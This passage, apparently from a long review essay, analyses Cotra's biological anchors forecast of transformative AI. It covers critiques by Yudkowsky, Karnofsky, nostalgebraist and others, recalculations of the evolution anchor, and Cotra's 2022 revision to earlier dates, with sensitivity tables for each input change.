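Scott Alexander made a more mixed set of changes when he reviewed the report in February 2022. He gave 20% weight to every anchor except the genome anchor, which he set to zero. He cut the limit on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, and lengthened the halving time of computing prices from 2.5 to 3.5 years. These spending, growth and price changes delay the date. He also let requirements halve every 1.5 years, which brings it forward. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes made little difference.

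His result could make the model seem insensitive to its inputs, when in fact his changes partly cancelled out. Kokotajlo's changes seem to have mostly moved the median in the same direction. Each input in both sets is defensible on its own, but the two medians are 35 years apart.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* in December 2021 as a dialogue between himself, his younger selves and various others, including an imagined Open Philanthropy. The essay begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared the brain's computing power with the trend in hardware and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, which reached his projected level in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive by 2010. His estimate for the brain, 1e13 FLOP per second, was within two orders of magnitude of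 Cotra's.

Under Cotra's framework, Moravec went wrong by estimating the computation needed to run a model and overlooking the far greater amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a mistake but thought there was a more basic one. A machine may work differently from a brain, just as a car moves without contracting leg muscles, and he saw no reason to expect such a machine to use a similar amount of computation. He thought even less of the evolution anchor, because researchers trying to understand a problem search in a completely different way from natural selection.

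He also argued that the largest advances come from new approaches, which a steady halving time cannot represent. The imagined Open Philanthropy replied that a new approach might need more computation, as deep learning did compared with what Moravec had in mind. Yudkowsky granted that this was possible but expected new methods to need less, because they would probably learn less like evolution and more like a child. He did not offer a distribution of his own, but he advised planning on no more than two years of warning.

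The essay's last argument is about how forecasters arrive at their dates. "Platt's law" is the observation that they tend to predict strong AI about thirty years after the time of writing. Cotra's calculation, published in 2020, had a median of 2052. Matthew Barnett, a forecasting researcher, fitted a line to past predictions and found that the typical gap was closer to 25 years. With either gap, one could still suspect that forecasters choose inputs that lead to a respectable date.

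Four years later, Yudkowsky applied this suspicion to Kokotajlo. In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he valued Kokotajlo's work on short timelines, given that it built on Cotra's. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his work as building on hers and described how he had reached 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, its users might as well admit that "the intuition comes first" and that they then choose inputs to match it.

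Kokotajlo remembered the opposite order, with playing with the model changing his intuitions, though he said it was hard to say exactly what had caused what. He readily agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. He regarded a model as a tool for stating, refining and sometimes changing intuitions, which he said still played a central role in his forecasts.

Another commenter defended the equation, though not its inputs, by comparing it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain factors. Early estimates ranged from a thousand to a hundred million. The commenter argued that this range does not make the multiplication wrong, and that the natural response to a bad input is to correct it. Yudkowsky replied that he could not imagine anyone building something sound on that foundation.

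The first objection is that users choose their inputs to suit a date. The second is that computation has no dependable relation to the arrival of TAI, so even inputs chosen honestly would give a meaningless result. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the 2021 essay, addressed the second objection. He argued that researchers usually develop new methods once they have enough computation to experiment with, so growth in computation also indicates progress in ideas. If he is right, the model can be informative without predicting any particular breakthrough, though users could still choose convenient inputs.

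### Karnofsky's reply about bounds

Karnofsky defended the report as a way to set limits on a reasonable forecast. In November 2021 he wrote that he agreed with most of the weaknesses people had pointed out. He did not expect anyone to build TAI through one enormous training run, and like Cotra he thought a lack of data or training environments could delay it. He wrote that a climate model is meant to include every major factor and pinpoint a temperature, whereas Cotra's framework leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. He still found it useful for judging which probabilities would be hard to defend.

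| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

The figure for 2060 shows how he used the model. By then, according to the report, developers will be able to afford almost any training run that anyone has proposed as necessary, and they will have had forty years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived. On most subjects he would translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he thought claims about TAI carried a burden of proof, so he made an openly subjective adjustment to 50%.

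When Yudkowsky's essay came out the next month, Karnofsky answered that most of it attacked assumptions the report explicitly does not make. This is a good reply to anyone who reads 2052 as a precise prediction. It is less effective against the charge of fitting, because the bounds depend on the inputs too. Kokotajlo got a median of 2030 from the same spreadsheet that was supposed to support those bounds. His median implies a probability above 50% by 2036, which is outside the range Karnofsky found reasonable.

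Karnofsky has since changed his mind about that limit. In the thread Yudkowsky started, Karnofsky put the probability of TAI by around 2031 above 50% and said Kokotajlo had been more correct in an earlier exchange between the two of them. He also defended his decisions at the time, arguing that a 10% to 50% probability of TAI by 2036 was enough to justify urgent work. He said he had spent a good deal of time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only three, five or ten years.

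### Telling learning from fitting

The timing of Kokotajlo's change in views is better evidence of how he reached his 2030 median than the date itself. He told Karnofsky in late 2021 that he had held timelines of 20 to 30 years until about two years earlier. This would put the change at around the end of 2019, most of a year before Cotra released the spreadsheet. Both of his recollections are approximate, and he may have changed his view in several steps. Still, the dates suggest that the model refined a view he was already forming.

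Better evidence comes from people whom the report pushed in an unwelcome or unexpected direction. Shah's median was about 2040 in 2019, before he read the report, and even after he later moved towards shorter timelines, it was 2045. Karnofsky said that Cotra's work had lengthened his timelines by showing him that some arguments for early dates were weaker than he had thought. Kokotajlo learned about horizon length from Cotra and her colleague Paul Christiano, and for a while it persuaded him that current methods were fundamentally less efficient than the brain, which counted against his own conclusion. Alexander's experience was closer to what Yudkowsky described. He saw that Cotra's date was about the average of what he already believed and did not change his view.

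Users can also say in advance what would change their inputs, which makes it harder to adjust one later to protect a predicted date. Karnofsky told Kokotajlo that he would move to 15 years or less if, for example, developers trained impressive models on tasks that gave a reward only once in 100,000 steps or more. He would then doubt that computation was still the obstacle. Kokotajlo said he would lengthen his timelines to 20 or 30 years if there were an AI winter, or if the leading laboratories worked on a clearly described problem for several years without solving it. He also put a 20% chance on a point of no return within five years, and accepted that its absence would count against him.

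The spreadsheet has no such protection. It recalculates the probabilities after every change, so a user can see the effect of each edit and stop when they like the answer. A user could guard against this by writing down every input and the reason for it before looking at the result, then publishing the inputs, reasons and result. Kokotajlo published his reasons for a lower requirement, but his account of the 2030 run contains only the result.

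Sharing a model did not make its users agree either. *AI Timelines*, a discussion published in November 2023, gives three medians for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's was 13, and Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil's was 40. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

Some rows leave more room for fitting than others. Anyone can compare the entries for prices and training budgets with new data every year, so a convenient choice there will not last long. The anchor weights are much harder to check, and Kokotajlo made his largest changes to them. The size of a transformative model is nearly as hard to check. Cotra's estimate of it rests partly on a short document by Christiano that compares human designs with natural ones, such as solar panels with leaves, and finds that nature is usually ahead by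 a few orders of magnitude.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Shah called the support for that comparison "very small and fragile", though he still considers the approach better than the alternatives. He suggested defining the performance measures in advance, adding more examples, and repeating the exercise with the technology of 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap is similar across fields at each date. He did not blame Open Philanthropy for not doing this, because he thought the few people who could do it had more important work.

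## Two tests of single assumptions: hardware progress and the evolution anchor

Users who change several inputs at once, as Kokotajlo and Alexander did, cannot easily tell which change moved the date. Two other reviews each examined one assumption. The blogger nostalgebraist asked what would happen to the forecast if computers stopped getting cheaper. In a 2023 draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt recalculated how much computation evolution had used. The price of computation affects all six anchors, while the evolution figure affects only one, which has a weight of 10%.

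### If computers stopped getting cheaper

Nostalgebraist argued that the model's forecast depended almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name for the steady fall in the price of computation. If that price falls for long enough, a developer can eventually afford any required amount of computation, even enough to simulate hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

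Cotra's best guess gives this argument some support, because all six median requirements become affordable between 2029 and 2077. A reader who trusts the trends can therefore expect TAI this century whichever anchor they choose.

Nostalgebraist reduced the hardware progress in Cotra's forecast to measure the effect on the probability of TAI by 2100. He divided that progress into a 144-fold gain from conventional improvements and an extra speedup.

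| Hardware improvement | Final FLOP per dollar | Year prices get there | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | – | 34% |
| 144 × 6 | About 1e20 | 2045 | 52% |
| 144 × 600 | About 1e22 | 2062 | 66% |
| 144 × 60,000 (Cotra's forecast) | About 1e24 | 2078 | 78% |

The two middle columns follow from AlphaStar's 1e17 FLOP per dollar and Cotra's assumption that compute prices halve every 2.5 years. The last row matches the template's ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar, so the test appears to consist of lowering that one entry. Setting the ceiling arbitrarily high raises the probability only to 88%, presumably because prices still take 2.5 years to halve.

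The 52% comes from an 864-fold improvement, or nearly three orders of magnitude, which adds 18 percentage points. The next four orders of magnitude add 26 points, so each adds about 6 throughout the table. The 52% is easy to misread as the effect of a sixfold speedup, which would make the model look erratic.

The steady increase comes from the width of Cotra's distribution over the 2020 training requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, which praised the report but doubted that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much, puts that width at more than 20 OOMs. Spreading 100% of the probability over 20 OOMs gives each an average of 5 percentage points, with somewhat more near the middle.

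An extra OOM of affordable compute has the same effect whether it comes from cheaper chips or a larger budget, and lowering every requirement by an OOM has that effect too. The importance of hardware therefore depends on how much of the total growth it supplies. The simple formulas give these amounts for the best guess:

| OOMs gained since 2025 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
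| Larger budgets | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Better algorithms (average, by anchor weight) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Hardware accounts for half of the growth by 2100 but less than a third by 2036. Nostalgebraist's claim therefore describes Cotra's probability for the whole century well but her forecast for the next decade or two poorly. The three ceilings in his table have no effect before about 2045, so her 18% probability by 2036 does not change.

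With no hardware progress after 2025, the short horizon median becomes affordable in 2042, less than six years later than in the best guess. But the medium horizon median does not become affordable until after 2200, because spending has reached 1% of GDP and the model allows no further algorithmic improvement.

The 34% must reflect growing budgets as well as algorithmic progress, although Nostalgebraist attributed it to algorithmic progress alone. If spending also stayed at $1 billion, a developer could never afford more than 4e26 FLOP. Even after all the algorithmic progress the model allows, only the lifetime anchor, which has a weight of 5%, would have a median below that.

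### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied to nostalgebraist on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He agreed that the model needs Moore's law to hold until developers have enough computation, but saw this as one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. Given those assumptions, he thought the model was still useful for calculating when TAI will become affordable. He added that AI seemed on track to reach that point before Moore's law broke down, so the assumption had not mattered much.

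Alexander is right that the model does more than restate the price trend. With the same trend, the short horizon median becomes affordable in 2037 and the evolution median in 2077. That 40-year difference comes from the anchors, and it would matter a great deal to someone deciding what to do about AI.

His comparison with a meteor is too generous. A meteor strike is very unlikely and isn't in the spreadsheet, whereas the maximum FLOP per dollar has its own row, and Cotra had little confidence in her entry. Her appendix estimated about six OOMs of further improvement and treated four as a conservative figure. Four OOMs correspond roughly to the third row of nostalgebraist's table, where the probability by 2100 is 66% instead of 78%. A forecaster who takes that lower limit seriously should include it in the probability.

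### The aside about algorithms

Nostalgebraist also briefly warned readers about the algorithmic forecast. He quoted Cotra's statement that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. He praised her openness but complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

He was a little unfair in describing the forecast as based on one paper about image classifiers. That paper was Cotra's main source, but she also used Paul Christiano's summary of Katja Grace's 2013 study of algorithmic progress in six fields. Christiano thought the results were consistent with requirements halving every 13 to 36 months. Cotra did not examine the study in detail, partly because Grace had done most of the work before the deep learning boom. The two sources are still thin evidence for six halving times and six limits,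 and Cotra expected many readers to change her numbers.

Changing only the halving times can make them seem unimportant. If requirements halve every year for all six anchors and the maximum improvements stay the same, the probability by 2036 rises from 18% to roughly 25%, but the median of 2052 moves by only about a year. The median moves so little because, even at Cotra's slower rates, four of the anchors, with a combined weight of 70%, have reached their maximum improvement by 2052.

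Alexander concluded that nostalgebraist's general point was right, because a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Later evidence showed that algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra assumed, so the aside about algorithms turned out to matter more than the main argument about Moore's law.

### What the evolution figure counts

Cotra's figure for evolution is the product of three rough numbers, with a nematode worm standing in for the average ancestor:

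1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second for each animal = 1e41 FLOP

The 1e16 seconds stand for the billion years or so since neurons appeared. (A billion years is closer to 3e16 seconds, but such differences are small compared with the other uncertainties.)

Together these animals perform 1e25 FLOP every second. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 2.1e25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which is about two seconds of evolution by this count. Ahuja and Schmidt found this suspicious, since GPT-4 can do much more than one would expect from two seconds of worm evolution.

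The evolution anchor is supposed to be a soft upper bound, but the calculation counts only neurons. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment.

The compute needed to simulate that world depends almost entirely on how detailed it has to be. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested the game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere as possible reference points. Running the hardware for either one for a billion years would take between 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 1e41. Even a much more detailed world need not change the total much. The Earth's surface is about 5e14 square metres, so a simulation that spent 2e10 FLOP per second on every square metre would only double the figure.

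At the other extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose assumed a simulation of individual atoms. He multiplied 1e10 people by 1e28 atoms each, added a factor of a million for other life and the environment, and assumed one FLOP per atom per second. Over 1e16 seconds, this comes to 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt considered the factor of a million arbitrary and one FLOP per atom much too low, because atoms interact. They also doubted that every atom in every person mattered to the development of intelligence.

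Another objection is that evolution may have been lucky. People can only ask how intelligence evolved on a planet where it did, so Earth's history may understate how long the process usually takes. Ege Erdil estimated that correcting for this could add as many as 6 orders of magnitude. The correction could also be zero if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last ten million years, because they were then probably not the unlikely steps.

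Ahuja and Schmidt originally planned to estimate the computation needed to simulate the world. They spent about 15 hours trying to define the simplest simulated world that could produce intelligence, and found that every choice about its size, detail and duration was a guess. They were also shifting from what evolution did to how little people might need to simulate. They turned instead to energy, which is easier to measure.

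### From sunlight to FLOP

The energy methods all use the same equation:

maximum FLOP = energy available to the Earth ÷ energy needed for one FLOP

Erdil had proposed this approach, using an energy budget of 4e24 joules a year. For the cost of computation he started from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

energy per bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

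Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, the minimum is about 3e-23 joules. The Earth's annual energy budget would then be enough for about 1e47 erasures.

Erdil made four reductions to this number:

- 2 to 3 OOMs because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- 4 to 5 OOMs because real systems use far more energy than the minimum;
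- 2 to 3 OOMs because most of the energy does not contribute to evolution;
- 2 OOMs because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3.

He ended up with 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. This is 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

Ahuja and Schmidt sought a tighter limit by replacing Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human. They assumed that people get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average. This seems safe, since the Earth reflects about 23% of incoming sunlight and the atmosphere absorbs another 29%. Treating all the energy as if it passed through people should therefore overestimate the computation.

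**The caloric approach** divides the energy in a person's daily food by the number of seconds in a day, and then by the brain's FLOP per second. With 2,000 kilocalories a day and Cotra's 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain, one FLOP uses about 1e-13 joules.

**The brain energy approach** counts only the energy the brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so one FLOP takes about 2e-14 joules. With this lower figure, the same sunlight could power more computation, so the upper bound is higher.

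| Method | Published upper bound (FLOP) | Published best guess (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6e46 | 6e41 |
| Caloric | 2e40 | 2e37 |
| Brain energy | 6e40 | 9e37 |

Ahuja and Schmidt proposed 2e40 as a new upper bound for the evolution anchor, one-fifth of Cotra's 1e41.

These results do not fit the equation. Erdil's budget is 4e33 joules over a billion years. Dividing by 1e-13 joules per FLOP gives 4e46 FLOP, about two million times the published caloric bound.

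The Landauer row suggests a likely cause. The Earth receives about 1.74e17 joules of sunlight every second, or 5.5e33 joules in a billion years. That is enough energy for about 2e54 bit erasures at room temperature. The published 6e46 is smaller by a factor of about 32 million, the number of seconds in a year. The calculation seems to have multiplied energy per second by a number of years. Correcting this would raise the caloric bound to about 5e47 and the brain energy bound to about 2e48. Both would then be far above Cotra's figure and give no reason to lower it.

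Another problem with entering 2e40 in the model is that it is an upper bound on what evolution could have computed, whereas the model needs a median for what TAI would require. Ahuja and Schmidt also called the conversion of energy into FLOP "very weird" and were not sure that computation is a suitable measure of what evolution did.

### How much the date moves

If a user enters 2e40 anyway, the shift for the evolution anchor is −0.7. Its median requirement becomes affordable in 2072 instead of 2077.

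The overall median moves much less. In 2052, affordable compute is 4.3 OOMs below the evolution anchor's median requirement. If the distribution is a bell curve with Cotra's standard deviation of 5 OOMs, about 20% of it lies below affordable compute. The anchor has a weight of 10%, so it adds 2 percentage points to the total. Lowering the median requirement to 2e40 raises the share to about 24% and the contribution to 2.4 points. Cotra's curve rises by about 1.5 points a year around then, so the extra 0.4 points bring the overall median forward by about three months.

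The table compares this with other changes. The effects on the median are estimates from the same simple formulas, and the last two rows use nostalgebraist's probabilities for 2100.

| Change to the best guess | Effect on the median | Effect on the probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution requirement 5 times lower | 3 months earlier | +0.5 points |
| Evolution requirement a million times higher | 1 to 2 years later | −4 points |
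| All six requirements 5 times lower | About 4 years earlier | About +3 points |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar 100 times lower | None | −12 points |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar 10,000 times lower | Decades later | −26 points |

The evolution requirement is one of the most uncertain inputs in the model, with proposed values from below 1e41 to 1e60, but it is also one of the least influential on the median. Even an infinite requirement could remove only the 2 points that the anchor contributes in 2052. A much smaller error has a greater effect if it applies to all six anchors, because it changes every term in the sum.

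An input's influence also depends on which result a reader uses. Lowering the maximum FLOP per dollar by a factor of 100 does not change the median, because prices do not reach the new limit until 2062, but it lowers the probability for the century by 12 percentage points.

The evolution figure matters much more to someone who uses the anchor on its own. Karnofsky did this to argue, deliberately conservatively, that even if TAI required as much computation as evolution, there would be about a 50% chance of it by 2100. With Erdil's 1e45 FLOP, the chance falls to a little under 25%. Sempere's worry about the missing environment is therefore reasonable for Karnofsky's argument, even though addressing it barely changes Cotra's overall median.

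Ahuja and Schmidt also identified the computing power of the human brain as an uncertain and influential input. Carlsmith's review included estimates from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP per second, although his central range was much narrower. The brain estimate affects all six anchors, and it affects the three neural network anchors twice. If the true figure were ten times lower than Cotra's, the median would come about eight years earlier.

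## Cotra's own revision in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra published new dates for TAI, with a median ten years earlier than her previous one. She had finished most of the work on the report two years before, a month after OpenAI released GPT-3. She listed separate reasons for the change, most of which correspond to an input in the spreadsheet or the notebook.

### The new dates

| TAI by | Cotra in 2020 | Cotra in August 2022 |
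|---|---|---|
| 2030 | – | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

The best guess spreadsheet gives 18% for 2036, and the 15% in the table is Cotra's own rounder figure.

She measured the change in odds. Raising the probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% raises the odds from 0.18 to 1 to 0.54 to 1, about threefold. If she updated correctly, what she learned in those two years was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. For 2050 the ratio is only 1.5. Her forecast therefore became narrower as well as earlier. In 2020 her probability rose from 10% to 60% between about 2032 and 2064, and in 2022 it made the same rise between about 2026 and 2050.

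Cotra reached these numbers by judgment, without rerunning the files. She presented them as her personal timelines, expected them to be volatile, and said that even in 2020 she would have given noticeably different figures on different days. She also listed pressures on her judgment. She had a motive to revise slowly, because a large change would make people doubt that her earlier view had been reasonable. In the other direction, most of her friends believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long.

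The shape of the forecast also suggests judgment. Commenters on LessWrong worked out how much probability her figures assign to each period.

| Period | Percentage points added | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to 2026 | 10 | 2 to 3 |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 | 1.0 |

The yearly probability falls by about half after 2026 and then more than doubles. The spreadsheet would probably not produce such a dip, because affordable compute grows steadily and each anchor's distribution covers many orders of magnitude. One commenter suggested lowering the probability by 2026 from 10% to 5%, and another suggested moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit too high and was tempted to move it, though she expected her intuition to keep changing day to day.

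Other readers questioned the steep drop after 2040. If TAI had not arrived by then, her figures implied only a 20% chance that it would arrive in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on large training runs was growing quickly because it had started from a low level, and that growth would have to slow once a run cost tens of billions of dollars. The spending limit in the spreadsheet has the same effect. A commenter agreed that growth would slow eventually, but said such a steep drop made sense only if one was fairly sure the slowdown would come right around 2040. Uncertainty about the date would smooth the curve.

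### A lower bar for TAI

The first change on Cotra's list was to her view of what a transformative model had to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model would only need to automate enough machine learning research and engineering, meaning most of the work, to make AI progress many times faster. That progress could then produce systems that automate science and much else.

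In Cotra's simplified example, human researchers would need another ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, but only one year if they had AI developers that made the field ten times faster. The date when researchers can train the AI developers therefore matters more than the date when they can train the AI scientist.

Under this argument, TAI still means AI with an effect on the world as large as that of the industrial revolution, but a different model leads to it first. Cotra expected this model to be "appreciably smaller", because automating one field should be easier than automating all of them. By the training formula, a model ten times smaller would need 1.8 OOMs less computation.

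She also expected shorter horizons. Her original estimate had a median of several subjective hours, mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn difficult new skills about as efficiently as people do. A model that automates AI research may not need this ability. It can train on far more code than any person reads in a lifetime, including companies' private code, and on recordings of engineers at work. Much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. AI research also suits brute-force search, in which a model tries many small changes to a network or its training method.

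Cotra had not concluded that efficient learning was cheap. She had seen little evidence of that in the two years since the report, and she rejected two examples that other people had offered:

- **Few-shot learning.** A language model can translate a sentence into French after seeing a couple of examples. But the model already knows both languages, and a bilingual person would understand the task at once, so this is a very short learning problem.
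- **EfficientZero.** The system took about two hours of play to learn how an Atari game behaves, and then used search to play it. Cotra compared those two hours with the 15 to 60 seconds that a person needs to see what is going on, not with the time a person needs to become good at the game.

A commenter thought the second comparison was unfair because the person has already spent years watching objects move and collide. That is a reasonable complaint about EfficientZero, but it isn't the evidence Cotra was looking for. She would have been impressed by a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently in a few hours, or by one that did well on language tasks after reading only as many words as a person does in a lifetime.

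One commenter raised a more serious objection to the lower bar, arguing that Cotra treated human labour as the main limit on AI research, when computation limits even many small experiments. The record scores on two difficult tests, MATH and MMLU, had come from fairly simple methods and an enormous amount of computation. Automated researchers would still have to wait for the same computers. If the commenter was right, making the researchers ten times faster would speed up progress by much less than that, and a model that could do only AI research would be further from TAI than Cotra supposed.

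Another reader doubted that small changes to networks and training methods would save enough computation to make training with medium and long horizons feasible. Cotra's argument depends on either savings of that size or a new learning method, and the search for a new method is much less well defined.

### The GPT-N anchor

Once short horizons seemed more likely, Cotra looked again at those that need the least training compute. The short horizon anchor has a median horizon of 32 subjective seconds. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, so its horizon is about one second. Training a brain-sized language model would therefore take about 32 times less compute than the anchor's median, a difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

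Cotra made this a separate anchor, "GPT-N", and gave it significant weight. It implies a median requirement of about 3e29 FLOP. The anchor allows for developers to train a model to predict text and then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, as long as this takes far less data than the original training. She thought this was the most likely way for the anchor to turn out right.

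The template has no seventh column for a new anchor. A user who wants to try GPT-N can enter −1.5 as the shift for the short horizon anchor, which brings its crossing forward from late 2036 to late 2032. But this replaces the original short horizon anchor. To keep both, the user has to add a column or reuse one with little weight, such as the lifetime anchor's.

### Trends that respond to investment

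The spreadsheet extends past trends in prices, spending and algorithms at fixed rates. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had not put much thought into them. She now wanted instead to estimate how much progress a given increase in research spending produces, and then forecast the spending. If AI products earn a lot of money before TAI arrives, companies will invest more in chips and algorithms than they did in the past, and progress should speed up. AI systems that do part of the research would speed it up further.

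The spreadsheet can only approximate this. A user can shorten the halving times, but the new rates apply from 2025 onwards, whether or not AI has become useful by then. For example, if prices and requirements both halve every two years, the short horizon crossing moves from late 2036 to late 2034. In a proper version, each year's rates would depend on what AI could do the year before. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, was already working on the research behind such a model.

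The halving time of compute requirements turned out to be the input that most needed changing, but Cotra did not simply shorten it. Astral Codex Ten later put the actual rate of algorithmic progress at 200% a year, compared with 30% in her model. A commenter on the 2022 update had asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years. He had heard from people including Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, that more recent data suggested a doubling every year.

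### The price of computation in 2020

The hardware correction is the easiest change to enter. Cotra had estimated that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020, and she now thought that this was almost ten times too low, for three reasons:

- **Newer chips (2.5 times).** She had used Nvidia's V100 chip as her reference. It was an old design by 2020, and the A100, which came out that year, did two to three times as much computation per dollar.
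- **Bulk prices (2.5 times).** She had used the ordinary rental price of about $1 an hour, but large companies pay two to three times less.
- **Better use of the chips (1.5 times).** She had assumed that a training run gets a third of a chip's theoretical maximum. Developers had since raised this to about half.

Multiplying the three gives 9.4. The original figure can be checked against the V100, which performs at most about 1.25e14 FLOP per second. Running at a third of that rate for an hour, it performs 1.5e17 FLOP for about a dollar.

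Cotra treated this as a one-off change to the starting point. As far as she knew, the later trend had roughly matched her projection. In the template, the entry for FLOP per dollar in 2025 rises from 4e17 to about 3.8e18, and everything else stays the same.

How far this moves the date depends on how fast the gap between affordable and required compute closes in the model. Until about 2042, cheaper hardware narrows the gap by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and larger budgets narrow it by 0.15. Better algorithms narrow it by another 0.10 a year for the short horizon anchor, or 0.15 for the medium and long horizon anchors.

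short horizon: 1 ÷ (0.12 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 2.7 years per OOM

medium and long horizon: 1 ÷ (0.12 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 2.4 years per OOM

The correction of nearly one order of magnitude therefore moves the short horizon crossing from late 2036 to early 2034. The long horizon crossing moves from 2062 to 2055, because it comes after spending and algorithms have reached their limits, when each order of magnitude takes about 7.5 years.

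For the six anchors together, the correction moves the calculated median about five years earlier, from 2052 to 2047, and raises the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 18% to about 23%. Those five years are half of the ten-year shift in Cotra's median, although she put the correction near the bottom of a list arranged roughly by importance. The correction explains only about a quarter of the rise in her probability for 2036, so most of that rise must come from the lower bar and the shorter horizons. Rerunning the calculation would have shown her how much the correction contributes to each change.

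### Why Chinchilla pushed the date back

One of Cotra's reasons supported longer timelines. She had assumed that the data needed to train a model grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, mainly because of measurements that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. In 2022 DeepMind retested the relationship and found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. Its demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or 20 tokens per parameter. It did better than much larger models trained on less text.

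Cotra's method fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data a model of that size needs, and Chinchilla raises that estimate. Many people saw Chinchilla as a reason to expect TAI sooner, since developers could now get a better model for the same money. That follows if a forecaster instead starts from GPT-3 and asks how much more computation would make such a model transformative.

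In the notebook's training formula, the number of examples changes from K × P^0.8 to K × P, so the total grows as N² instead of N^1.8. A user who replaces the 0.8 with a 1 also has to lower K, because its value suited the old exponent. Otherwise, the data for a model with 3e14 parameters increases by a factor of almost 800. In Cotra's video game example, K was 1,700, while Chinchilla's ratio implies 20.

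With the new K, the full-sized model needs 6e15 examples, counting each token as one example. That is about nine times the 6.5e14 that the old formula gives when K is 1,700. But the report's median, as a commenter pointed out, is only 22 trillion examples, and the new figure is about 270 times that. The requirement therefore rises by between 1 and 2.4 OOMs. The low end of that range cancels the hardware correction for the neural network anchors, and the high end outweighs it. Cotra judged that, taken together, her reasons for earlier dates were a lot stronger than those for later ones.

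Commenters disputed the direction of the change. One pointed out that the old training method still works as well as before, so discovering a better one cannot increase the compute needed for any particular result and should only bring TAI closer. Another replied that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. A better method reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. But if the goal is a model the size of the brain, and the brain itself got about the right amount of data for its size, then the model needs more data than Cotra had thought.

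A third commenter questioned whether the brain got the right amount of data for its size. An animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, both very difficult, so evolution may have produced brains that are too large for the data they receive. A developer can collect more data much more easily, so a model far smaller than the brain might match a person. Other readers objected that people learn from much less text than language models do, so a rule based on internet text may not apply well to brains.

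The third commenter's argument shows a weakness in changing only the exponent. If Chinchilla shows that a developer should use more data for each parameter, it also gives a reason to expect a smaller model, which could cancel the effect of the extra data. A user can enter both changes, but Chinchilla does not show how much smaller the model could be.

It is also unclear where the data would come from. Nostalgebraist had estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available for training, which is about a seventh of the 22 trillion examples in the report and a tiny fraction of 6e15. Audio, video and private text would help, and developers can make up for some missing data with extra computation. The spreadsheet has no row for a data shortage, so a user has to represent one by raising the requirement.

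### How much the changes add up to

The table applies these changes one at a time to the short horizon anchor, using the simple formulas. The smaller model only illustrates the lower bar.

| Change | Effect on the gap in 2025 | Median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Late 2036 |
| Corrected FLOP per dollar | 1.0 OOM smaller | Early 2034 |
| One-second horizon (GPT-N) | 1.5 OOMs smaller | Late 2032 |
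| Model ten times smaller | 1.8 OOMs smaller | Early 2032 |
| Chinchilla, with the same model size | 1.0 to 2.4 OOMs larger | 2039 to 2044 |
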